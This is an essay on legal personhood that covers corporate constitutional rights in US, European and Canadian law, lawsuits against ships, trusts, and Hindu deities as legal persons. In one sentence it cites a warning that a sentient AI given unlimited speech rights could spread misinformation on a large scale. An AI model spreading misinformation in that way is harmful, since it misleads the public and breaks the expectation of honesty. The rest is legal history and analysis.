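In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), federal prosecutors investigating the tobacco trade ordered a company officer to bring the company's papers to a grand jury, and he refused. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment protected the company from unreasonable searches, because a corporation is "an association of individuals under an assumed name" and those individuals do not give up their protection by organising. But the Court denied the company the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. The justices said that this right was personal to a witness, and that a state that charters a company must be able to inspect its books to see whether it has abused its powers. As Blair and Pollman point out, the need for inspection would seem to be an equally strong reason to deny the company protection from searches.

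The Court set two other limits in these years. It said in 1906 that the liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment belonged to natural persons, not artificial ones. In 1909 it held that a company could be guilty of a crime committed by its employees. The railroad in that case had argued that a fine would take money from innocent shareholders, but the justices thought the law could not control interstate commerce if the companies engaged in it could not be punished.

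### Speech, elections and religion

The first corporations to win free speech rights were newspapers and civil rights groups, and it was easy to say whose freedom they represented. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on newspapers that sold advertising. In 1958 it ruled that Alabama could not force the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a non-profit corporation, to reveal its members' names.

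In 1976 the Court ruled for consumer advocates who had challenged a Virginia law that stopped pharmacists from advertising drug prices. It protected the advertising because consumers had an interest in hearing the prices, so it did not have to decide whether a pharmacy company had opinions of its own. *The Long History of Corporate Rights* (Winkler, 2018) describes how companies then used the decision against labelling and disclosure laws, including laws meant to help consumers.

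Political spending came next. Massachusetts barred banks and business corporations from spending money on referendums that did not materially affect their business, and the First National Bank of Boston wanted to oppose a proposed income tax. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. The majority said political speech is valuable to the public whoever pays for it, and cited *Santa Clara* in a footnote when rejecting the argument that the Fourteenth Amendment did not protect companies' political speech.

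Justice Byron White objected that shareholders invest to make money and do not share a set of political views. Justice William Rehnquist thought a business corporation needed the power to own property but did not obviously need political speech. He added that the privileges that helped it in business "pose special dangers in the political sphere".

*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) extended corporate speech rights to candidate elections. Citizens United, a non-profit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable television during the 2008 primaries. Federal law prohibited corporations from using their general funds for such broadcasts shortly before an election, though they could pay for them through separate political committees. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the government may not suppress political speech because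 the speaker is a corporation. The majority described corporations as associations of citizens and relied on the public's interest in hearing them. The ruling covered business corporations as well as non-profits, but left in place the ban on corporations giving money directly to federal candidates.

Four years later, in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Court again ruled five to four, holding that a 1993 statute on religious freedom protected closely held companies, meaning companies with few owners. Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with 23,000 employees, belonged to a religious family who objected to some of the contraceptives that federal rules required its health plan to cover. In federal statutes, "person" normally includes corporations, and the majority reasoned that protecting the company protected the people who owned and controlled it. Because the right came from a statute,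 Congress could remove it. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg asked why owners should be separate from their company only when it suited them. Taney had made a similar objection in 1839.

American corporations still have no constitutional right to vote or privilege against self-incrimination. In 2011 the Supreme Court also rejected AT&T's claim to "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act.

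### Winkler's argument

Winkler argues that corporations won their rights mostly through lawsuits, without persuading the public that they deserved them. Women and racial minorities, who lost nearly all their early cases, also campaigned in public. A large company can treat a risky constitutional case as a business expense and hire the best lawyers. Companies used rights that others had won, such as those under the Fourteenth Amendment, but they also brought some of the earliest successful cases on free speech and searches, and those rulings later helped individuals.

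Winkler's more surprising claim is that corporate personhood usually limited these rights. In *Deveaux*, the tax collector's lawyer insisted that the Bank was a separate legal person, while the Bank's lawyer pointed to its members. Winkler compares looking past the company to its members with veil piercing, which courts rarely use to make owners pay a company's debts but have often used to give the company its owners' rights.

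The pattern has exceptions. In *Letson* the Court treated the railroad as a separate entity, which made it easier for companies to sue and be sued in federal court. People could also point to shareholders to restrict a company. When Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress to ban corporate political contributions, which it did in 1907, he argued that directors should not spend shareholders' money on politics. Both examples support Dewey's view that either side can use any theory of the corporation.

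Many opponents of *Citizens United* want a constitutional amendment declaring that corporations are not people. If Winkler is broadly right, such an amendment might not undo the decision, because the majority relied on the rights of the association's members and its audience. Winkler also notes that an amendment removing every corporate right would let the government take a company's property without compensation or censor a newspaper company. *The Corporate Baby in the Bathwater* argues that the law can recognise corporations as persons and give them some rights but not all.

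### Whether small powers grow into large ones

Companies first secured access to court and protection for their contracts and property, then protection from searches, and much later rights to political speech and religious exemptions. Pollman's *Reconceiving Corporate Personhood* (2011) concludes that the doctrine of corporate personhood began with the limited purpose of protecting individuals' property and contracts, and that the Supreme Court expanded it without a coherent explanation.

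The rights corporations already had plausibly helped them win more. Owning property lets a company pay for lawyers, and the power to sue lets it keep asking courts for more rights for longer than any human lives. Each success becomes a precedent that later judges can apply to a different kind of right, as the majority in *Bellotti* did with a remark from a tax case. The Court's 1906 distinction between property and liberty, which had looked like a firm limit, no longer held seventy years later.

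On the other reading, the rights always belonged to human beings. Blair and Pollman argue that the Court has never given a corporation constitutional rights for its own sake, but only to protect the people it represents, such as the college's donors, or people outside it, such as consumers who want to know drug prices. This explains why a newspaper company has a strong claim to free speech and why nobody seriously argues that a company should vote, since its shareholders already can. It would also mean that an entity with no human members could own property and sue indefinitely without gaining political rights.

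This second reading describes the judges' opinions better than it describes the companies in their cases. Blair and Pollman themselves say that by about 1910 the largest corporations had thousands of changing shareholders and no longer resembled identifiable groups of people. They would therefore require courts to identify the people whose right is at stake and check that those people joined the corporation for a purpose related to that right. This test could protect a campaigning non-profit while still allowing limits on a large public company's political spending.

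The argument from listeners is harder to limit to corporations. If the public's interest in hearing speech is enough to protect it, it should not matter whether the speaker has members. Katherine Forrest (2024), in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, warns that a sentient AI with unlimited speech rights could spread misinformation on a large scale. The corporate cases do not establish such a right, but its supporters could cite the reasoning in *Bellotti*.

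The cases suggest that companies could seek wider rights because they could already own property and sue, and that courts usually granted those rights for the sake of the people behind the companies or the people listening to them. Companies also needed judges who were willing to extend constitutional protection.

### Companies in European and Canadian law

Companies in other countries can also own property and sue, but their wider rights have developed differently. European governments wrote some of these rights into treaties from the start. A 1952 protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", and companies can bring claims to the European Court of Human Rights.

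The European Court of Human Rights later extended other rights to companies. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), it held that freedom of expression covered an electronics company that wanted to show a Soviet television broadcast at a trade fair. In *Colas Est v. France* (2002), it applied the right to respect for one's home to the offices of road-building companies, after inspectors had seized documents there without a judge's warrant.

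European human rights bodies have been more cautious about companies' religious and political rights than about their property rights. In 1979 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the European Court of Human Rights, decided that a profit-making Swiss company could not invoke freedom of religion to avoid a church tax. In 2013 the Court voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, which an animal rights group had challenged. These decisions suggest that property rights do not inevitably lead to the political rights that American companies have.

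The clearest limit on corporations' rights is still that they cannot vote, though there are local exceptions. In the City of London, the capital's financial district, businesses can appoint voters for local elections.

Germany's 1949 constitution extends basic rights to domestic juridical persons as far as the nature of each right permits. Canadian judges have drawn similar distinctions case by case. In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court held that a company has no protection against cruel and unusual punishment. The case involved a Quebec company that faced a minimum fine of about C$30,000 for building work without the proper licence. The majority said the company could not base its claim on the people behind it, because it was a separate legal person.

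## Why ships can be sued

Courts usually gave companies rights for the sake of the people behind them. Ships have people behind them too, but courts have let creditors and accident victims claim against a ship even when its owner had done nothing wrong. A lawsuit against a ship is called an action in rem (Latin for "against the thing"), while a lawsuit against a person or a company is an action in personam. Court papers can name the ship as the defendant. In 2009 Justice Rares of Australia's Federal Court heard *Euroceanica (UK) Ltd v The Ship "Gem of Safaga"*, in which one ship was the defendant in place of two others.

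### An unpaid repair bill

Suppose a cargo ship arrives in Baltimore with a broken engine. Its captain orders $400,000 of repairs, and the ship leaves before anyone pays. The owner is a foreign company with no office, bank account or other property in the United States. The repair yard could sue the owner, but it would probably have to do so abroad, or win in America and then ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. The yard may also sue the ship itself, a right the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in a 1919 case about ship repairs.

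The yard can do this because it has a maritime lien, a claim attached to the ship. A garage that repairs a car can often keep it until the customer pays, but usually loses that right when it returns the car. A maritime lien arises automatically when the yard does the work, and it stays with the ship at sea. It binds a later buyer who paid a fair price and knew nothing about the debt, as Corcione (2013) explains in *Bring the vessel to court*. Sailors also have liens for their wages, and collision victims have them for the damage the ship caused. Not every country gives repairers a maritime lien. English law gives them only a statutory right to arrest the ship, and they have to start their lawsuit before the owner sells it.

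A year later the ship calls at Norfolk, Virginia. The yard files its claim and a marshal arrests the ship, which means nobody may move it. In the old English ceremony, the marshal held the warrant against the mainmast, nailed up a copy and chalked an anchor on the ship.

An idle ship loses money every day, so the owner will usually post security, such as a bond or an insurer's guarantee. The marshal then releases the ship, and the security takes its place while the court decides the dispute over the bill. If nobody comes forward, the court sells the ship. The buyer takes it free of all earlier claims, which attach to the sale price instead.

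Say the ship is old and sells for $500,000. Keeping and selling it cost $100,000, and the crew are owed $150,000 in wages, which are paid before the repair bill. The yard gets the remaining $250,000 of the $400,000 it is owed. It can't collect the rest in this lawsuit because it sued only the ship. If the owner had come to court to defend the case, an English judge could have ordered the owner to pay the whole debt.

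The practical reason for letting creditors sue a ship is that it is often the only property its owner has within reach of their courts, and it may leave within days. This also helps owners, because a captain far from home can get an engine repaired on credit. The repair yard can sue the ship if it isn't paid, so it doesn't need to investigate a company on the other side of the world before starting work.

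### The ship as offender

In several nineteenth-century cases, American judges wrote about the action in rem as though the ship itself had done wrong, instead of explaining it in these practical terms.

The brig *Palmyra* was a privateer, a private warship that the king of Spain had commissioned to attack enemy vessels. Its crew had plundered American merchant ships, and in 1822 a United States warship captured it. An 1819 law against piracy allowed the government to confiscate such a vessel, but the owners' lawyer argued that the government first had to convict somebody of piracy.

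In *The Palmyra* (1827) the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument. Justice Joseph Story explained that a felon traditionally lost his goods as part of his own punishment, so the Crown had to convict him before taking them. But when goods were confiscated under a statute like this one, he wrote, "the thing is here primarily considered as the offender". He added that Congress had provided no personal punishment for the acts in question, so requiring a conviction would have made the law useless. The owners still got their brig back, because the judges were divided about the facts.

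The owners of the *Malek Adhel* had a more sympathetic case. Their brig left New York in June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage to the Pacific, with a cannon and some pistols for protection. Over the next few weeks its captain, Joseph Nunez, attacked several ships for reasons nobody could work out. One of the lawyers compared his behaviour to an insane man's. When the brig reached Brazil, the crew told the American consul, and the navy seized the ship. Everyone agreed that the owners had neither ordered nor expected the attacks.

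In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a brig even though the firm that owned it was innocent. Justice Joseph Story wrote that courts treat the ship as the offender "from the necessity of the case", because there was no other adequate way to suppress such wrongs or compensate the victims. He quoted Chief Justice John Marshall, who had conceded in an earlier case that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" but thought that the crew animated the ship and the captain spoke for it. The Court returned the firm's cargo, partly because the firm was innocent. Story based this distinction between ship and cargo on the wording of the statute and on public policy, and did not claim that a brig can be guilty.

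Unlike these two cases, *The China* (1868) involved a private debt. A British steamship leaving New York hit and sank the brig *Kentucky*. New York law had compelled the steamship to take a local pilot, and the collision was entirely his fault. The steamship's owners argued that they should not have to pay for the mistakes of a pilot the state had forced on them. English courts would have agreed and released both the owners and the ship.

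The U.S. Supreme Court held the steamship liable. Justice Swayne wrote that the collision itself creates a lien, which the ship carries "into whosesoever hands it may come", and that a ship's responsibility does not come from the ordinary law of employers and employees. He also pointed out that a pilot could seldom pay for a sunken ship, so a victim who could claim only from the pilot would be least likely to be compensated in the most serious accidents.

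The most elaborate description of a ship as a person comes from a case about a deserter. Russia had sent 53 men to Philadelphia to collect the *Variag*, a cruiser being built there. One of them, a conscript named Alexandroff, left for New York and said he wanted to become an American. A treaty allowed Russia to reclaim deserters from its ships of war, but his lawyers argued that the unfinished *Variag* was not yet a ship.

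In *Tucker v. Alexandroff* (1902) Justice Brown wrote that "a ship is born when she is launched". Before that, he said, it is a heap of wood and iron. Afterwards it has a personality of its own, can make contracts, and can commit wrongs and has to pay for them. It can also go through a kind of bankruptcy, in which a court sells it to pay its debts and it starts a new life free of them. Writers on maritime law often quote this passage, but nobody in the case was suing the ship, the *Variag*, and Brown needed only to decide whether a launched hull counted as a ship under a treaty. In *Thames Towboat Co. v. The Francis McDonald* (1920), a company that had worked on a launched but unfinished schooner relied on his words, but the Court refused to treat the launch as decisive for that kind of contract.

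The idea that a thing can be guilty has survived in confiscation cases. In 1974 the Court cited *The Palmyra* when it let Puerto Rico keep a yacht on which police had found marijuana, although the company that had leased out the yacht knew nothing about the marijuana.

### Swords, horses and railway engines

Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the Supreme Court, thought that Story and Marshall were unknowingly continuing a very old practice of punishing animals and objects. He collected examples in *The Common Law* (1881). The Book of Exodus required the stoning of an ox that killed someone. The Athenians banished an axe. Under Roman law, if a slave or animal caused harm, the owner could hand over the offender instead of paying. Holmes concluded that the original aim was revenge on the thing itself, and that compensation came later.

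The English version was the deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". If an object or animal caused a death, the coroner valued it and the Crown took it, in theory to spend on pious purposes, even if the owner was not to blame. A man who lent a sword lost it if the borrower used it to commit murder, and a man who bought a horse lost it if someone it had struck before the sale later died. For centuries an indictment for homicide had to state the value of the weapon, even a sixpenny penknife. A ship was also forfeit if someone fell from it and drowned in fresh water, because lawyers reasoned that the ship's motion had caused the death.

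By the nineteenth century owners normally paid a sum of money, and juries often kept it small. Railway accidents made juries less lenient. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslip at Sonning, west of London, and killed at least eight passengers travelling in open wagons. A coroner's jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and wagons. Railway companies disliked these unpredictable penalties and challenged them in court. Bereaved families did not receive the money, and the common law did not let them sue over a relative's death. In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand and, in a separate act, allowed families to claim damages from whoever was at fault. In a railway accident this was usually the company, a legal person with money of its own.

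Holmes believed that the liability of ships had the same origin. The buyer of an offending ship could lose it, just as the buyer of the horse could. The rule on sailors' wages seemed to fit this theory too. Sailors whose ship sank lost their pay, as if the ship were a debtor who had died, but they could claim against any part of the wreck that came ashore. The usual explanation was that the rule made sailors work harder to save the ship. Medieval owners could also hand over the ship and owe nothing more, an early form of limited liability.

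He admitted that the practice must have made some sense to survive. Claimants could not easily pursue foreign owners through foreign courts, but they could have the ship seized in port. He described the idea that the ship had to pay as "a dramatic way of saying that somebody's property was to be sold".

Holmes's history is less certain than his examples suggest. He admitted he could not find a fifteenth-century authority that an old case had cited for suing the ship alone. Swayne had traced the ship's liability to the customs of medieval merchants, not to deodands. The Canadian maritime lawyer William Tetley, whom Corcione cites, traces the English action in rem to the practice of seizing property to force an unwilling defendant to come to court. Even if Holmes was right about the origin, convenience would still better explain why shipping nations kept the rule after they had stopped blaming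 objects for harm.

### Is the owner the real defendant?

Tetley's history supports a different account of the action in rem. Under the personification theory, the ship itself is the defendant, while under the procedural theory, arresting the ship is a way to bring its owner to court. English judges moved towards the procedural theory in *The Dictator* (1892), holding that an owner who comes to court to defend the ship becomes personally liable as well.

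The difference decided a case about a cargo of ammunition. In 1987 the *Indian Grace* was carrying shells and other munitions from Sweden to the Indian government when a fire broke out. The crew threw a few shells overboard, and the Indian government sued the shipping company in Cochin for that small loss and won. It also claimed a far larger sum in England for damage to the whole cargo, and served that claim on another of the company's ships. An English statute of 1982 prevents a claimant who has won abroad from suing the same party again on the same grounds. The Indian government argued that it was not suing the same party, because it had sued a company in India and was suing a ship in England.

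The trial judge accepted this, but the Court of Appeal did not. In *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (1997) the House of Lords ruled for the shipping company. Lord Steyn said the idea of a ship as a defendant "was always a fiction". He compared it to scaffolding that had helped the admiralty courts defend and extend their powers, and that later judges could take down. The owners became parties to the case when the claimant served the papers on the ship, even if they never came to court.

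Teare, in *The Admiralty Action in Rem and the House of Lords*, objected that the decision could not explain why a maritime lien survives the sale of a ship. A buyer who has never heard of a collision owes the victim nothing, so if the lawsuit is really against the owner, it is hard to see why the buyer should lose the ship. Lord Steyn had noticed this difficulty but put it aside because the case did not involve a lien. Corcione agrees with Teare and adds that the procedural theory also fails to explain why a claimant may arrest a different ship with the same owner. That second point seems to support the opposite conclusion, because the ship that the Indian government arrested had never carried the munitions and was connected to the fire only through its owner.

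Courts elsewhere have been reluctant to follow the House of Lords. According to Mondaq's *The right to arrest a vessel in an action in rem*, Australia's Federal Court has limited the ruling to the kind of statute it concerned. West, in *Arbitrations, Admiralty actions in rem and the arrest of ships*, argues that treating the ship as a defendant is useful to claimants precisely because it is artificial.

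A third possibility avoids most of these problems. In *The Avon* (1873) a federal court in Ohio said that a lawsuit to enforce a maritime lien enforces a property interest in the ship. On this view the victim of a collision is in much the same position as a bank with a mortgage on a house. The bank can have the house sold even after it changes hands, and the law doesn't need to treat the house as a person. Swayne made a similar comparison in *The China*. This seems the best explanation of why liens survive a sale, but it doesn't explain why the law gives a lien to a collision victim, who never agreed to any security.

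France has no action in rem, so a creditor there sues the shipowner. The creditor can still have the ship arrested as the owner's property, even for a debt unrelated to shipping. This is fairly strong evidence that ships became defendants for convenience, since claimants in other countries accepted a different method that achieved much the same result.

The Supreme Court also set the fiction aside when it would have made the government liable. During and after the First World War, government ships on public service collided with private vessels, and the victims could not sue the United States without its consent. They argued that each ship had become liable at the moment of the collision, and that a court could enforce the claim once the ship was no longer in government service. Holmes, by then a justice, wrote the opinion rejecting this argument in *The Western Maid* (1922), also reported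 as *Ex parte United States*. The opinion calls the ship's personality "a fiction not a fact" and holds that it could not create a liability that the government had never accepted.

### Debts without rights

According to Brown, a launched ship can be sued in its own name but can sue only "in the name of her owner". If another vessel damages it, the owner brings the claim and keeps the money. A salvage reward, the payment for rescuing a ship or cargo in danger, likewise goes to the owner and crew of the rescuing ship.

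| | Company | Ship in an action in rem |
|---|---|---|
| Owns property | Yes | No, it is property |
| Owes debts | Yes | Yes, up to its own value |
| Answers for harm to others | Yes | Yes, sometimes when its owner does not |
| Sues | In its own name | Only in its owner's name |
| Who acts for it | Directors, who owe duties to the company | The captain, and in court an owner or lender protecting his own money |

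Unlike an infant who owns a house, a ship has no guardian. An owner who posts security for it does so to protect his own investment. If he decides that the ship isn't worth the security, he can leave it to be sold, and nobody will object on the ship's behalf.

Holding a ship liable works, even though the ship has no rights, because it is valuable and hard to hide, so the court has something to sell. Any proposal to make an AI system itself liable would also have to give the court something to sell.

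Ships have been defendants for centuries but, unlike American corporations, have not won wider rights. They could not pay lawyers or start a case. Their owners could, but had no need to seek rights for the ships because they could already claim whatever they wanted in their own names.

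## Trusts and Hindu deities: property held for a purpose

The law of trusts and the law of Hindu deities both deal with how to set property aside for a child, a chapel or the worship of a god. English lawyers usually gave the property to someone who had to use it for that purpose, which avoided creating a new legal person. Judges in India instead made the deity itself the owner.

### How a trust works

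Suppose Ruth wants to provide for her eight-year-old grandson, Tom. She transfers a house and £200,000 to her friend Helen, who agrees to hold them for him. Ruth is the settlor, Helen is the trustee and Tom is the beneficiary. Helen becomes the legal owner, so her name is on the title to the house, but she must use the property for Tom and keep it apart from her own. If she goes bankrupt, her personal creditors can't take the trust property. A trust therefore provides some of the same asset partitioning as a company.

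The law firm Pillsbury explains in *REIT Citizenship and the Impact of Americold Realty Trust on Jurisdictional Challenges* that a traditional trust is a relationship between trustee and beneficiary, not an entity. At common law, it is therefore usually a mistake to say, as people often do, that "the trust" owns the house. As trustee, Helen both owns and manages it, so she sues in her own name if a tenant stops paying rent. If she has the roof repaired, the roofer's claim is against her, though she can normally repay herself from the fund. By contrast, in the arrangement that Kurki describes for infants, the child owns the property and a guardian manages it.

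Once Ruth has set up the trust, she can't give Helen orders unless she reserved that power. Tom can enforce the trust, with an adult acting for him while he is a child. A court can make Helen account for the money, repay what she took or give up her position. If she gave the house to her brother, Tom could recover it. If she sold it for a fair price to a buyer who knew nothing about the trust, the buyer would keep it, and Tom would have to claim against Helen and the proceeds of the sale. A charitable trust has no beneficiary like Tom to enforce it, so in England the Attorney General can sue on the public's behalf.

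### Medieval uses and Maitland's chapels

The trust grew out of a medieval arrangement called the use. A landowner transferred land to several friends, who promised to hold it for him during his life and afterwards for whomever he named. He did this because the common law did not let him leave most land by will, and because his lord collected payments when an heir inherited. If the friends owned the land jointly and replaced members of the group who died, there was no inheritance to charge for. Franciscan friars, who had vowed to own nothing, lived in houses that other people held for their use.

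The common-law courts regarded the friends as the owners, so a dishonest friend could keep the land. By the early fifteenth century disappointed families were complaining to the Chancellor, a senior royal minister, who ordered the friends to keep their promises as a matter of conscience. Trust law began largely as a remedy for abuse by the people holding the property. The Crown lost revenue from these arrangements, and in 1536 Henry VIII secured a statute that treated the person who benefited from a use as the legal owner. Lawyers found ways around it, and the modern trust emerged in the following century.

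The English legal historian F. W. Maitland argued in his essay "Trust and Corporation" (1904) that the trust had served England as a substitute for incorporation. A group without a charter could give its property to trustees and carry on as if it were a corporation. His examples included the Inns of Court (the societies to which English barristers belong), the London Stock Exchange, and the chapels of Protestants outside the Church of England, who could hardly have expected a hostile government to grant them charters. Maitland had translated some of Gierke's work and sympathised with the real-entity theory. He liked the trust because it let groups develop without asking the state to recognise them.

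Trusts had a serious drawback as a substitute, because trustees must use property for the purpose for which they received it. In 1900 most of the Free Church of Scotland merged with another church, but a small minority refused. Four years later the House of Lords awarded the Free Church's property to the minority, because the majority had departed from the principles for which the trustees held it. The minority could not have run all those churches, so Parliament passed an act in 1905 to divide the property.

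### From relationship to entity

American investors turned the trust into a form of business. Massachusetts restricted corporations that dealt in land, so in the nineteenth century Boston investors began transferring buildings to trustees in return for shares they could sell. The trustees owned the property and ran the business. To avoid liability for its debts, the investors had to give up control, because courts treated investors who could control the trustees as partners. Massachusetts later allowed creditors to sue the trust itself, which made it more like a corporation.

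In 1988, Delaware passed what is now its Statutory Trust Act. The act lets people file a certificate to create a trust that is a separate legal entity, and so a legal person in the same sense as a company. The trust can sue and be sued in its own name. Its investors have the same limited liability as shareholders in a Delaware corporation, and their personal creditors have no claim on the trust's property. Many investment funds use this form, which keeps the flexibility of a trust because the founders write most of the rules themselves.

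The difference between the two kinds of trust decided a case about a warehouse fire. As Whittemore recounts in *Americold Realty Trust v. ConAgra Foods, Inc*, several food companies sued in a Kansas state court after a fire destroyed products they had stored in an underground warehouse owned by Americold Realty Trust. Americold was a real estate investment trust, a business organised under Maryland law to hold property for its shareholders. It argued that the two sides were citizens of different states, had the case moved to a federal court, and won there.

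When the food companies appealed, the judges noticed that nobody had told the court which states Americold's shareholders came from, according to Midpage's summary of *Conagra Foods, Inc. v. Americold Logistics, LLC*. Neither side had raised the issue. Americold replied that only its trustees' citizenship mattered, relying on a 1980 Supreme Court decision about a Massachusetts business trust whose trustees had sued in their own names.

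In March 2016 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. A corporation has its own citizenship, but an unincorporated entity has the citizenship of all its members. According to the Constitutional Law Reporter (2016), Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained that a traditional trust is only a relationship and cannot itself go to court, so its trustees sue and are sued instead. Maryland law, however, treated Americold as a separate entity. Its shareholders had votes and ownership interests, so they counted as its members. Americold's earlier win no longer stood, and the dispute went back to the state courts.

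Later judges have applied the distinction to trusts of the older kind. The Texas Lawbook reports a case involving a company called Hometown, whose only member was a bank acting as trustee. The defendants wanted the court to look beyond the bank to the members of the trust, but the judges held that only the bank's Ohio citizenship mattered. So creditors can't tell from the word "trust" in a name whether they are dealing with an entity or with a trustee who is personally liable.

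### Land given to a god

Hindu rulers, merchants and families had given land for the worship of particular deities for centuries before British judges had to decide who owned it. The manager of such a gift, called a shebait in northern India, looked after the image, arranged worship and collected the rents, but unlike an English trustee, he did not become the owner. The founder had given the land away and was often long dead, and the worshippers changed over time. Colonial officials also wanted to know whom to tax. The Supreme Court of India (2019) reviewed this history in its judgment on the disputed holy site at Ayodhya and concluded that judges had recognised deities as legal persons out of necessity and convenience.

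An early case arose in the 1880s at a temple in Dakor, in western India. The temple's income had barely covered its costs for centuries but had recently grown a great deal, and its attendants claimed the offerings as their private property. Justice West of the Bombay High Court said the attendants presented the idol as a god when inviting gifts and as "a mere block of stone" when keeping them. He held that a legal person represented by the idol could own cash and jewels as well as land. The attendants therefore had to answer for how they used the offerings.

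On the judges' theory, a Hindu deity is a legal person because it embodies the founder's purpose. The judges did not make God a legal person. An English court later pointed out one difficulty with doing so, that if two temples went to court, the same supreme being would be both plaintiff and defendant. The image is not quite the owner either. A man who died in 1890 left property for the worship of the goddess Kali, but nobody consecrated the image until 1894. The Calcutta High Court upheld the gift because its real recipient was the religious purpose, which already existed. In another case, a flood carried away an idol, and the managers refused to hold worship at its replacement. The court held that the endowment had survived, so they still had to use the income for worship.

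Judges could have chosen a different owner. In 1904 Justice Ayyangar of the Madras High Court suggested that the worshippers might form a corporation that owned the temple's property, and thought it would make no practical difference. He preferred the deity because people already spoke of it as a person. This suggests that there had to be an owner for practical reasons, and that judges chose the deity because of religious custom. In *The eternal deity* (2020), the India Foundation, a think tank, complains that the Supreme Court relied on English and Roman law instead of Indian philosophy. Convenience is certainly an incomplete explanation, because the people who gave land to a god were not trying to solve a legal problem.

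The deity can own property, sue, be sued and pay income tax, but it does not benefit in the way Tom does. In a 1956 case, India's Supreme Court said that the true beneficiaries are the worshippers, who gain a place to pray. The deity's powers have also not grown as American corporations' rights did. In 2018, supporters of a ban on women of menstruating age at the Sabarimala temple argued that its celibate god had a constitutional right to privacy. Justice Chandrachud answered that a deity's limited rights under ordinary law did not necessarily bring constitutional ones. In the Ayodhya judgment, the court likewise warned judges against extending a legal person's rights beyond the purpose for which they had recognised it.

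### Three brothers and an idol

A dispute in a wealthy Calcutta family tested whether a deity had interests separate from those of its managers. Mutty Lal Mullick had consecrated a household idol before his death in 1846. His three grandsons later took yearly turns as shebait, the idol's manager. Two of them lived beside the shrine. The third, Pramatha, had a house elsewhere and moved the idol there during his years in 1911 and 1914. When he wanted to move it again in 1917, his brother Pradyumna objected. Their father had signed a deed in 1888 that dedicated the shrine to the idol and prohibited anyone from removing the idol unless the family provided another shrine of at least equal value.

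In *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), one lawyer argued that the idol was family property. When the judges pressed him, he said that the father could have thrown it into the river. The Privy Council in London, then India's highest court of appeal, rejected this argument. It called the idol a "juristic entity" and compared the shebait to someone managing a child's inheritance. The deed had given the idol a building without giving anyone ownership of the idol. If the idol was to move, the court said, "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected".

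The shebait expresses the idol's will, but the three shebaits in this case, who were brothers, disagreed. The judges noticed that each was defending his own rights and that nobody was speaking for the idol, although the outcome could seriously affect it. They sent the case back and advised the Calcutta court to appoint a disinterested "next friend", a person who conducts a lawsuit for someone unable to do so. They also wanted the women of the family to join the case, because the women had a right to worship but no share in the management.

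### When the manager is the problem

A shebait can have a personal stake in the property. He often receives part of the income, and his position can pass to his heirs. Normally only he may sue for the deity, so strangers cannot bring cases that would bind the deity if they were lost. The rule fails when the shebait is the wrongdoer. In one case that reached India's Supreme Court in the 1960s, temple managers had made the temple's property their own through a settlement with the public board that supervised them.

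The Court let worshippers challenge that settlement in their own names. But worshippers who sue this way can obtain only a declaration that the transaction doesn't bind the deity, and cannot recover the land. In a second case from the same decade, the Court allowed a worshipper to sue as the deity's next friend and recover the property for the deity. The judges reasoned that a shebait who had sold temple land would seldom sue to undo his own sale, and that replacing him first would take too long.

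A next friend can also harm the deity, since he may secretly side with the other party, or run out of money and lose a case that the deity should have won. For this reason, a Calcutta judge argued in 1942 that worshippers should sue only in their own names. In the Ayodhya case, the Supreme Court of India held that a worshipper can act for the deity without a prior appointment if the shebait fails in his duty, but that judges must examine the worshipper's motives and competence if another party seriously contests them. Judges do not hand recovered land to the next friend, and can set up a new scheme of management. Under India's Civil Procedure Code, a state's Advocate General, or two or more interested people with the court's permission, can also ask a court to remove the manager of a public religious trust.

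| | Traditional trust | Delaware statutory trust | Hindu deity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the property | The trustee | Usually the trust | The deity |
| Who sues | The trustee | The trust | The shebait for the deity, or a next friend if he fails |
| Who benefits | The beneficiaries | The investors | The worshippers |
| Who can challenge a bad manager | The beneficiaries, or the Attorney General for a charity | The investors | Worshippers, or the Advocate General for a public trust |

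These remedies may come too late. If a guardian neglects to recover a child's land, the child can usually sue after growing up, because the time limit for suing is suspended until then. Some lawyers argued that a deity is a child that never grows up, so its right to sue should never expire. A Madras court agreed in the 1920s, but most judges rejected the idea, and one court objected that nobody would pay a fair price for temple land if the sale could always be undone. Under the older law, a person who openly occupied a deity's land for twelve years could keep it. A monastery in southern India, which was a legal person in much the same way, had no head between 1915 and 1939. The Supreme Court held that the time limit had kept running even while the monastery had no lawful representative to object.

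### The Ayodhya judgment

The most famous deity to go to court is Ram, who many Hindus believe was born in Ayodhya, in northern India, on a site where a mosque, the Babri Masjid, stood for centuries. On the night of 22 December 1949, a group secretly placed idols of Ram inside the mosque, and officials then took control of the building. A Hindu worshipper sued for access in 1950, and a Hindu religious order, the Nirmohi Akhara, sued to manage the site in 1959. The Sunni Central Waqf Board, which looks after Islamic endowments, later claimed the site as a mosque. In 1989 a retired judge, Deoki Nandan Agarwal, filed another suit as next friend of two plaintiffs, Ram as the resident deity and Ram's birthplace. A crowd demolished the mosque in 1992.

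The Nirmohi Akhara argued that it was Ram's shebait and that Agarwal therefore had no right to sue for him. The Waqf Board's lawyer supported this argument because, if accepted, it would have removed the deity's claim. The judges asked whether the Akhara was acting against its own deity by trying to stop his lawsuit. The Akhara then offered to drop its objection if the next friend's side recognised it as shebait. The Supreme Court refused to let the parties settle the question this way, because a shebait's decisions bind the deity.

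The order had to prove that it had actually managed the idols, and it failed. Several of its witnesses contradicted themselves, and one said there was no harm in lying to recover a religious place. Evidence that its priests had conducted worship was not enough, because a priest is normally the shebait's employee. The next friend could therefore sue.

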